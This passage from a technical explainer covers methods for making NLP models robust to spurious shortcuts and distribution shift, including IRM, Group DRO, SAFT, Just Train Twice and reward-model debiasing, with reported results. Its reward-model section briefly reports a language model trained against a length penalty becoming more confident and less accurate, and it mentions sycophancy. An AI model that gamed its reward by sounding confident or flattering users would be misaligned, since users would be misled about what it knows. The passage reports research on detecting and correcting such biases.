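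He and colleagues broke the HANS results down by label and type of overlap, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With a shortcut model built from hand-made overlap features, BERT's F1 on non-entailed pairs rose from 7.8 to 70.9 when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, and from 0.4 to 41.2 when it copied an unbroken string of them. F1 on entailed pairs also rose, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. Deleting every training example that the shortcut model got right reduced BERT's MNLI accuracy much further, to 51.7%.

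### How much the developer must know

To use a shortcut model, the developer must know at least roughly what the shortcut is. He and colleagues tested whether rough knowledge is enough by inserting into each hypothesis a word that often revealed the label. Their shortcut model received the whole hypothesis, with no indication of which word was the cue. When the word revealed the label in 90% of training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data where the word was random, while the paired method lost about 5 points at most. When the word revealed the label in every training example, both methods did no better than guessing, because the training data had no examples in which the word was misleading.

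More precise knowledge of the shortcut produces larger gains, but it can come from the test itself. Clark and colleagues also used a reading-comprehension test with an added sentence that shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. A shortcut model based on word matching raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 48.3. Another version ignored pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never share those with the question, and reached 51.8. A developer would not know such a detail about future text. Clark and colleagues also used the test set to choose the penalty strength in these runs. With the better version, F1 on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

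Protection against one shortcut may not extend to another. He and colleagues tested models on sentence pairs with the phrase "false is not true" added, which can lead models to predict contradiction. For the BERT model that had improved so much on HANS, F1 on entailed pairs rose only from 2.4 to 4.3, even though its shortcut model could detect negation words. He and colleagues suggest that the odd phrase disrupts the model's predictions in other ways too.

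### Adding examples that break the shortcut

A developer who knows the shortcut can also add training examples in which it fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs generated from the HANS templates, without reusing any of the test pairs. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly to 84.4%. It also improved on comparisons from another dataset that weren't among the templates, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". The improvement was much larger on short sentences than on long ones.

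But a model can learn new shortcuts from the added examples. When McCoy and colleagues left out passive premises that entail their hypotheses and kept those that don't, BERT scored 0% on the missing type. It had probably learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

Counterfactual data are meant to keep a model from relying on shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. For example, Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers revise film reviews to flip the sentiment. If a horror film is still a horror film after the edit, "horror" appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps the classifier. The editor only needs to know what determines the label.

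The talk by He gives a small example of what can go wrong. The original data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). A simple word-counting classifier gives "book" a weight of +1 and "movie" a weight of −1, both of which are shortcuts. Editors then add "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). The weights of "book" and "movie" fall to 0, as intended, but so does the weight of "good", because the editor reversed the first sentence by adding "not", and "good" now appears once with each label.

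Results with real data are mixed for a similar reason. In experiments the talk describes, models trained on edited inference pairs did better on MNLI when the edits were more varied. Adding more pairs helped at first but soon made little difference, probably because editors kept making the same few kinds of change.

The edits can even strengthen a shortcut. With editing, the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% word overlap rose from 66% to 77%. An editor can create a contradiction by inserting "not", or an entailment by copying most of the premise. To prevent this, the developer has to check the edited data for such patterns, which again requires some idea of what the shortcuts are.

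### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. It requires labelled data from several known environments, such as different review sites, and the shortcut must be more reliable in some environments than in others, but nobody has to name the shortcut.

IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the text into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R^e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is

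$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best possible one in every environment separately, given the features that Φ provides. Checking this exactly would mean solving a training problem inside each step of another, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a penalty that is easier to compute:

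$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here Φ produces the prediction scores directly, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. If the gradient in some environment isn't zero, a different multiplier would lower the loss there. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 90% of horror reviews are negative on one site and 70% are negative on another, with equal numbers from each. A model that sees only the word "horror" does best on the combined data by giving "negative" a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score of s = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. On a site where a fraction q of horror reviews are negative, the gradient is

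$$\frac{dR^e}{dw}\Big|_{w=1}=s\,(0.8-q),$$

or about −0.14 on the first site and +0.14 on the second. These cancel out in the ordinary average, so ordinary training has no reason to change the model. IRM squares them first, so they add up to a penalty. A phrase like "a waste of two hours" that signals a negative review equally reliably on both sites would incur no penalty.

In this example, IRM would not remove the shortcut if 80% of horror reviews were negative on both sites, because the penalty would be zero. No fixed independence constraint suits every kind of shift, so the choice of what to hold constant has to match the shift.

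Peyrard and colleagues adapted IRM to language models in *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021). Their model has a shared network and a separate output layer for each environment, and training alternates between environments, updating the model to reduce the loss on one at a time. In controlled experiments, the method helped models ignore noise and specific spurious correlations, and improved predictions on text from new domains. These results are encouraging, but the experiments were easier than ordinary use because the researchers knew which patterns the models should ignore and could divide the data accordingly.

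In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski questioned whether the IRM objective leads to invariant features at all. They analysed data in which some features have a stable relation to the label and d others have a relation that changes between environments. For linear models, they proved that with d or fewer environments, some solution satisfies the IRM constraint while using the unstable features, and has a lower loss than the intended solution. The problem disappears in this setting when there are more than d sufficiently different environments. But a text may contain thousands of potentially misleading words, and few developers have thousands of labelled environments.

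Rosenfeld and colleagues' second objection applies to nonlinear models, including neural networks, and adding training environments doesn't resolve it. They proved that a model can almost entirely avoid the penalty on the training environments but behave like an ordinarily trained model on text that is different enough from them, because the penalty only measures behavior where there are training data. Training won't necessarily find such a model, but a small penalty doesn't guarantee robustness under a large shift.

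### Keeping the features from pretraining

Pretraining exposes a language model to far more varied text than any set of labelled reviews does. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, can overwrite some of the features learned in pretraining. One response is to keep most of the model's weights fixed during fine-tuning.

Last-layer retraining freezes everything except the final layer, which combines the model's features into a score for each label. Suppose that layer computes

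$$z(x)=w_a\,a(x)+w_h\,h(x),$$

where a(x) measures how approving a review is and h(x) indicates whether it concerns a horror film. Ordinary training gives w_h a negative value because horror reviews are mostly negative. Retraining the layer on a small set with equal numbers of positive and negative horror reviews moves w_h towards zero, with no change to the features themselves.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied this approach on images and text in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They found that retraining the last layer on group-balanced data could compete with methods that train the whole network against the shortcut. The developer needs to know the shortcut well enough to build the balanced set, but the set can be small because the layer has few parameters.

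The balance of the data matters more than the choice of layer. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Training only a final layer on 16 ordinary photographs per class gave an average accuracy of 36.2% on four shifted image sets, compared with 46.1% for fine-tuning the whole model and 47.8% for CLIP without fine-tuning. Freezing the features did not help when the new layer was trained on a few unbalanced examples.

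SAFT itself updates a small number of parameters throughout the model. It first calculates the average gradient over the fine-tuning data,

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

and selects the parameters for which the absolute value of g is largest. Because it averages before taking absolute values, a parameter that one example would push up and another would push down gets a low rank. It then fine-tunes the selected parameters and keeps the rest at their pretrained values. The developer doesn't need to know the shortcut or have data from several environments.

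Nguyen and colleagues tested SAFT on the five tasks in the BOSS benchmark. They used T5 for four tasks and DeBERTa for the fifth, finding names in text. SAFT updated between 0.025% and 0.05% of the parameters. The OOD columns in the table show the average over three test sets for each task.

| Task | ID, full fine-tuning | ID, SAFT | OOD, full fine-tuning | OOD, LoRA | OOD, SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
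| Sentiment | 91.22 | 89.62 | 56.15 | 57.71 | 58.29 |
| Toxicity | 85.43 | 85.31 | 65.23 | 64.77 | 66.66 |
| Inference | 89.25 | 86.65 | 46.21 | 46.77 | 48.18 |
| Question answering | 93.36 | 93.11 | 50.85 | 51.98 | 52.40 |
| Finding names | 79.4 | 76.6 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 56.5 |

SAFT improved average OOD results on every task, by 1.4 to 2.1 points over full fine-tuning, and lowered ID results by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Its lead over LoRA was at most 1.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues reported the setting with the best OOD results for each task. A developer without OOD labels couldn't identify that setting, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

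Results also differed widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. On inference, SAFT raised accuracy from 38.8% to 57.4% on one set and lowered it by about six or seven points on each of the other two. On toxicity, the whole gain came from AdvCivil, which also accounted for most of the benefit of rewriting. T5 without fine-tuning scored 79.5% on AdvCivil but 14.9% on ordinary comments, which suggests it labelled almost everything toxic. A model that stays close to its starting point may keep some of that tendency, which would raise its AdvCivil score without making it better at recognising toxicity.

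The CLIP experiments help separate the effect of updating few parameters from that of choosing the right ones. Full fine-tuning averaged 56.2% on the shifted image sets. Updating a random 0.1% of the parameters instead averaged 58.4%, and updating the 0.1% that SAFT selected averaged 61.3%. So a little under half of SAFT's gain over full fine-tuning came from leaving most of the model unchanged.

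### Is the fault in the features or the final layer?

IRM is meant to learn a better representation, whereas last-layer retraining assumes that the representation already contains what the model needs and that the final layer gives the wrong features too much weight.

For word overlap, there is good evidence that BERT has the useful features. It scored 0% when HANS swapped subject and object, but McCoy and colleagues cite earlier tests in which it handled grammar that depends on telling the two apart. They argue that it was never clear from MNLI how this information should affect the answer. BERT's quick improvement after they added suitable examples fits that explanation.

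Deleting the overlap feature from the representation can remove information that the task needs. The talk by He distinguishes shortcuts that a classifier can ignore from those it needs. A film's title and genre can be ignored, even though "Titanic" may predict a good review because famous films tend to get them. The word "not" is an unreliable sign of a negative review, but a classifier can't understand "not good" without it. Word overlap is also needed, since a model has to compare the words of two sentences to decide whether one follows from the other.

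The talk reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly removed directions in the representation that revealed a shortcut. Removing information about overlap also removed information the model needed for inference, so its accuracy fell. Balancing the data did not fully solve the problem either. A model trained on high-overlap pairs in which overlap no longer predicted the label still did worse on low-overlap pairs, which require it to recognise relations between different words.

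Typos are more likely to damage the features than to cause a problem in the final layer alone. If a misspelling splits "wonderful" into unfamiliar fragments and the network never recovers the word, reweighting the final layer can't restore it. The network has to learn features that tolerate the misspelling, and whether it does may depend on pretraining choices.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, is one such choice. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compares Adam, which rescales each part of the gradient separately, with Muon. Muon uses the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ to split the whole gradient M of a weight matrix into independent directions, each with a strength. It then sets all the non-zero strengths in Σ to 1 and updates the weights along UVᵀ, so a pattern that produces a weak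 gradient gets as large an update as a dominant one.

Ruan and colleagues pretrained language models on web text with Adam and with Muon, then tested them on text with inserted, dropped, swapped and mistyped letters. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, average perplexity was 39.70 with Adam and 37.89 with Muon. For a model with 354 million parameters, it was 33.64 with Adam and 31.92 with Muon, though these figures come from a single training run. Muon did better on all four kinds of typo and on corrupted images.

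The difference in perplexity of about 5% doesn't by itself show greater robustness, because a model that predicts all text better will usually predict misspelt text better too. A test of robustness would compare how much each model's perplexity rises when the typos appear.

Ruan and colleagues also analysed a simplified classifier in which each class has one feature of its own, of strength b, and one that it shares with the other n − 1 classes in its family, of strength a. They compared how strongly each optimiser separates families with how strongly it separates classes within a family. The ratio is

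$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With a = b and nine classes per family, the ratio is about 3.2 for Muon and 10 for Adam. A lower ratio means the classifier uses the two features more evenly. Ruan and colleagues proved that, with many large families and the same training loss, Muon leaves a wider average gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so noise has to be larger to change the answer.

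A developer can use Muon without knowing about shortcuts or environments, but must control pretraining. The proof covers a one-layer model, and the text experiments tested the effects of typos and later fine-tuning, not shortcuts like word overlap. Using features more evenly could help with such shortcuts, but it could also strengthen a weak misleading cue along with the weak useful ones.

### Shortcuts in reward models

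Shortcuts also affect chatbot training. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score answers, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to favour length itself, and the language model will become wordy.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that removing such a shortcut can push the language model towards another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that included a penalty for each token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

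A common correction estimates how strongly the reward R depends on a feature φ, such as length, and subtracts that part:

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-g\,\varphi(x,y).$$

The developer estimates g on a fixed collection of answers. Training then changes the answers, so the correction itself faces a distribution shift. In the usual form of this training, the best possible language model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R'(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

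where π_ref is the original model and β controls how far the new one may move from it. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternatives. A slight remaining preference for confident wording, hardly visible in the fixed collection, can therefore have a large effect on the trained model.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish between removing the shortcut, replacing it with another and overcorrecting so much that the answers get worse. This is true even if the developer knows the correct reward for every answer in the collection. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference-based training and found that none reported the evidence needed to show success, though some may have succeeded.

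Their remedy is to test on answers from the newly trained model and to measure correctness alongside several biases, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The developer must therefore know which shortcut to remove and which others might replace it.

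## How does training for the worst case work, and which shifts does it cover?

A shortcut model helps only if the developer has some idea of what the main model should ignore. With distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer instead chooses a set of possible test distributions and trains the model to do as well as possible on the one where it performs worst.

### The objective and its guarantee

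If 𝒰 is this uncertainty set, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Ordinary training is the special case in which the training distribution P is the only member of the set. If the test distribution Q is also a member, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

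because no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. Suppose the largest loss over the set is 0.5. The model's average loss is then at most 0.5 on every test distribution in the set. For a distribution outside the set, the inequality gives no information, and the loss could just as well be 5.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a set of distributions can be so large that it includes some on which no model does well. The swapped-label example from Michel's thesis is an extreme case. Suppose the set contains both P and a copy of P with the two labels swapped. If the model gives probability p to the label that is right under P, its loss is −log p under P and −log(1 − p) under the copy. The larger of the two losses is smallest at p = 0.5, so the most robust model gives both labels equal probability.

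Most DRO methods don't produce any new text. They give the existing training examples different weights, using the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\!\left[\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

If a kind of review is twice as common under Q as under P, each training example of that kind counts double. As Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) note in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, this works only if everything that can occur under Q can also occur under P, so reweighting can't account for a kind of text that is missing from the training data. Some uncertainty sets cover more. A set based on Wasserstein distance, for example, also contains distributions over inputs close to the training inputs. But that requires a measure of how close two inputs are, which is hard to define for sentences.

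### Reviews outnumbered by news

Reweighting can help when the training data contain only a little of the kind of text the model will be tested on. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, and it reached a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added enough news to make up 90% of the training text, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

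The second model had access to all the same reviews, so the extra text had made it worse. Ordinary training minimises average loss, and nine-tenths of that loss now came from news. The length of training probably contributed too, because every model trained for the same number of steps and the second model therefore saw each review about a tenth as often. Perplexity on reviews improved slightly when news made up 30% of the training text, and rose sharply only when the share passed 60%.

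A developer who doesn't know which part of the data users will resemble could try to guard against all of them. The corresponding uncertainty set contains every distribution that accounts for at least a fraction α of the training distribution:

$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha = \{\,q : \alpha\, q(x) \le P(x) \ \text{for every } x\,\}.$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the largest expected loss over all distributions in which no sentence is more than 1/α times as common as it was in training. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes it more simply as the average loss on the α fraction of training examples with the highest loss. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 training sentences, the model trains to reduce its average loss on the 100 sentences it currently predicts worst.

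Unfortunately, many of those 100 sentences will be garbled or ungrammatical ones rather than the reviews, because a good language model gives such sentences a low probability. Training then raises the probability of nonsense and lowers that of ordinary sentences. When Oren and colleagues guarded against every subset of sentences in this way, with α = 0.2, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 for every mixture of reviews and news.

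Their first fix was to guard only against changes in topic. They sorted the training sentences into ten topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that often occur together. The new uncertainty set lets each topic's share grow by a factor of up to 1/α, while the sentences within a topic keep their usual proportions. Garbled sentences therefore stay rare, whichever topic the model does worst on.

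The second repair concerns the loss. Some topics are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. Suppose a model's loss per word is 4.2 on news and 3.8 on reviews, and the best possible model would score 4.1 and 3.3. A comparison of raw losses puts all the effort into news, where the model can improve by only 0.1. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of the best possible model for the topic z:

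$$\ell(x,z;\theta) = \log p(x\mid z) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

This baselined loss averages 0.1 for news and 0.5 for reviews, so training concentrates on the reviews. Nobody knows the true p(x | z), so Oren and colleagues estimated its average for each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. If the estimates are all off by the same amount, the same topic still has the highest baselined loss.

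They call the complete method topic CVaR. During training, it ranks the topics by average loss and gives the worst topic as much weight as the set allows, then the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. Suppose α = 0.2 and three topics, from worst to best, make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the training data. The first topic gets its maximum weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The second could have up to 1.5 but gets the remaining 0.5, and the third gets nothing. (In practice, Oren and colleagues kept a small minimum weight for every topic.)

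When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on Yelp reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing about half of the increase that the news text had caused. It did almost as well as a version that had labels showing which sentences came from Yelp. The gain came mainly from typical restaurant-review sentences, such as praise for large servings. Ordinary training did better on review sentences about accidents and addresses, which are more like news.

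The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this result. Training became unstable for small values of α, so Oren and colleagues kept α at 0.2 or above. At 0.2, topics that make up 10% of the training text can grow to at most 50%, but the test text was 100% reviews. The method also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Hotel reviews mention rooms and locations more than food, but they resemble restaurant reviews in most other ways. A model can evidently benefit from DRO somewhat outside its uncertainty set if the test text is close to a topic that training has strengthened, although there is no bound on how far outside.

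### Group DRO

Topics found by an algorithm may not match the groups on which a model fails. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) have the developer define the groups and label every training example with its group. The uncertainty set contains all mixtures of those groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The objective is therefore

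$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where L_g is the average loss on group g.

Training only on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable, because the worst group may change at every step. Group DRO instead keeps a weight q_g for each group and adjusts the weights gradually:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}.$$

Suppose three groups have equal weights, their losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the step size η is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.221, 1.492 and 2.718. Dividing each by their sum, 5.431, gives new weights of about 0.225, 0.275 and 0.500. The model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, so the third group has 1.5 times the influence it would have if all three losses were equal. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would change the weights to about 0.134, 0.200 and 0.665. The extra calculation changes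 training time by less than 5%.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method with BERT on MultiNLI, the inference dataset that also contains the word-overlap shortcut. They studied a different shortcut, in which negation words such as "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence suggest a contradiction. They formed six groups by combining each of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

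| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained to convergence | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, trained to convergence | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 12 points, but only when training stopped early. When training continued to convergence, both models got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group. Training losses were then close to zero for all groups, which is optimal for both ordinary training and DRO. Worst-group accuracy on test data was low because the models had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

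Regularisation, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights, keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, which forces a trade-off between groups. Ordinary training then gives up accuracy on the rare group, while Group DRO protects it. On a set of celebrity photographs, a weight penalty 1,000 times the usual strength raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%, but stronger penalties didn't help BERT on MultiNLI.

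Small groups are the hardest to generalise from, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of examples n_g:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

With C = 1, the term is 0.1 for a group of 100 examples and 0.01 for a group of 10,000, so the smaller group needs a lower training loss before another group becomes the worst. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

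### Which shifts fit in the set

Suppose a developer sorts film reviews into groups by genre and label, then trains a classifier on them with Group DRO. The table shows which changes in the test reviews the guarantee would cover.

| Change in the test reviews | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| Documentaries go from 2% of the reviews to all of them | Yes |
| Negative reviews become much more common | Yes |
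| Most horror reviews are positive, although most were negative in training | Yes |
| Many reviews contain typos | Only if misspelt reviews have groups of their own |
| The reviews are about books | No, because no training group contains book reviews |
| "Sick" has become a word of praise | No, because the same text now has a different label |

The first three changes are subpopulation shifts. Training for the third also discourages the model from using a shortcut, which is to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. IRM can fail to remove this shortcut if the word is equally misleading in every environment, but Group DRO trains the model to do well on positive horror reviews, however rare they are. It can do this only because the developer thought of genre beforehand and had some positive horror reviews to train on.

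A "yes" in the table depends on the new reviews in each group resembling the training reviews in that group. If the new documentary reviews are full of slang, the test distribution is no longer a mixture of the training groups. The guarantee also applies to the expected loss on each group, but training measures the loss on a sample, and the two can differ a lot when there are only a few dozen documentary reviews.

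### Training without group labels

Group labels are expensive. To use Group DRO on toxic comments, for example, someone has to record every demographic identity that each training comment mentions. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this by using a model's own mistakes to find the neglected groups:

1. **Identify:** train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, then collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong.
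2. **Upweight:** train a new model on all the data, with λ copies of each example in E.

Early in training, a model tends to learn easy cues. If most horror reviews are negative, the first model will probably mislabel the positive ones, and the second model will train on those reviews more often. The procedure resembles the reweighting that Clark and colleagues tried, but it doesn't require anyone to choose which shortcut the first model should learn.

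Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and a set of online comments. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. It did much better than CVaR, which selects the highest-loss examples again at every step instead of selecting them once.

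The method still needs some group labels. The developer has to choose how long to train the first model and how many copies to make, and Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set with group labels was essential for making these choices. The length of the first stage matters a great deal because the method can fail if the first model overfits, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes. A model that fits every training example makes no mistakes on the training set, so there are no misclassified examples to copy.

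Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig instead use a second neural network, the adversary, which learns which examples to emphasise. In their 2021 version, the adversary is a language model that starts out fitted to the training data. Each example's weight is the probability the adversary currently gives it, divided by the probability the adversary gave it at the start. The method needs a model that can calculate the probability of a whole text, which is slow, and it has several settings that are hard to tune.

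The 2022 version needs only a network that gives each example a score f. Within a batch of n examples, the weights are

$$r_i = \frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(x_j,y_j)}}.$$

The classifier updates its parameters to reduce the weighted loss Σ r_i ℓ_i. At the same time, the adversary updates its own parameters to increase

$$\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_i r_i \log r_i .$$

The second term favors spreading the weight over many examples, and a larger τ strengthens this effect. With a batch size of one, the weight is always 1 and the method reduces to ordinary training, but it worked well in tests with batches of 16 or more.

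Michel and colleagues compared these methods on two text datasets. The first contains film reviews, with "so," added to the start of 95% of the negative ones and 5% of the positive ones. The second contains tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and its groups combine the label with the dialect that an automatic classifier detected. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training method | Film reviews, worst group | Film reviews, average | Tweets, worst group | Tweets, average |
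|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.15 | 95.09 | 19.57 | 81.56 |
| DRO over automatic topics | 5.18 | 95.00 | 16.48 | 80.49 |
| CVaR over single examples | 24.42 | 89.03 | 11.19 | 69.19 |
| Learned adversary, 2021 | 34.98 | 84.21 | 30.25 | 79.91 |
| Learned adversary, 2022 | 50.70 | 86.60 | 53.52 | 76.62 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71 | 77.91 | 55.23 | 72.43 |

On the tweets, the 2022 adversary came within two points of Group DRO without using any group labels, even to decide when to stop training. On the film reviews, it fell well short of Group DRO but did far better than an ordinarily trained model, which relied almost entirely on the added word. DRO over topics hardly helped, probably because the added word had nothing to do with the subject of a review. Oren and colleagues succeeded with the same general idea because their shift was a change of subject.

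Despite these gains, the 2022 adversary lowered average accuracy by 8.5 points on the film reviews and 4.9 on the tweets, and it requires training a second network. Every group in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results apply to subpopulation shift and not to new kinds of text.

An algorithm can also look for groups in the model's internal representations. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) builds on such a method to reduce social stereotypes in BERT models, and reports much less bias with little loss of performance. Its goal, however, is equal treatment of different demographics rather than accuracy on unfamiliar text.

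### Label noise

An example may have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected group or because its label is wrong, and CVaR treats both cases the same way. If 5% of the labels are wrong and α is 0.1, mislabelled examples could make up half of the data that training focuses on.

Michel and colleagues measured this by replacing the labels of 10% of the training examples in the film-review data with random ones. Average test accuracy fell by about 20 points (from 85% to 65%) for three methods that set weights from the loss alone, including CVaR, but by only about 5 points for the learned adversary. They attribute the difference to the fact that a network can learn a pattern shared by many examples more easily than it can pick out individual mistakes.

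The adversary has this advantage only if it doesn't take too many steps between the classifier's updates. When Michel and colleagues gave it extra steps in a small artificial test, worst-group accuracy fell, and it fell further with larger adversaries. With enough steps, a large adversary can approach the solution that puts all the weight on the examples with the highest loss.

Another response, proposed by Zhai and colleagues in 2021, is a version of DRO that leaves out a small fraction of the examples with the highest loss before finding the worst case. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it may also discard correct, unusual examples, which DRO is meant to protect. Group DRO is less exposed to isolated errors because it averages the loss within each group. It can still go wrong if one group has many more bad labels than the others, since that group's loss will stay high whatever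 the model learns.

### Is balancing the data enough?

Anyone with group labels can instead sample every group equally often, which is simpler. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with Group DRO, choosing the settings for each method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
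| Bird photographs | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Sampling the groups equally often produced most of the gain on the photographs but made the result on MultiNLI worse. Equal sampling accounts for differences in the groups' size but not in their difficulty. On MultiNLI, the model reached a very low training error on the rarest group but did worse on others as a result.

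In principle, other fixed weights could do better. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some choice of fixed weights always makes the DRO solution one of the best solutions for ordinary weighted training. This isn't true in general for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. In their counterexample, DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem.

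Later work was more favourable to balancing. Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2021 that simple ways of balancing groups or classes matched more complicated methods, including Group DRO, on standard benchmarks. They also found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained the features on one part of the data and the final layer on another. This method is close to last-layer retraining and has only one setting to tune, and its results compared favourably with those of Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

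These results weaken the case for Group DRO more than the case for group labels, because equal sampling also assumes that the developer knows which groups matter and has examples of each. A developer with good group labels could reasonably try equal sampling first and use Group DRO if some groups are much harder than others.

### When reweighting stops mattering

A more basic objection to both DRO and balancing is that changing the weights of training examples makes very little difference once a model fits them all. For an example with weight w, the gradient with respect to the score of the right label has size w(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that label. If p is 0.5 and the weight is 1, the size is 0.5. If p has risen to 0.999, the size is only 0.01, even with a weight of 10. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reweighting had little effect on neural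 networks without regularisation, as well as their own results on MultiNLI.

Early stopping avoids the problem, but the developer has to choose the right point to stop, usually using group labels on validation data. The problem is less serious in language modelling because many different words can follow a given phrase. Even an excellent model therefore has a substantial loss on most text, and improving it on one kind of text can make it worse on another. For this reason, some of the more recent applications of DRO are in training language models.

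### Choosing what a language model reads

Developers pretrain language models on a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and code, and have to decide how much of each to use. Xie and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called DoReMi, in which each source is a group. It first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model with Group DRO, using the difference between the two models' losses on each source:

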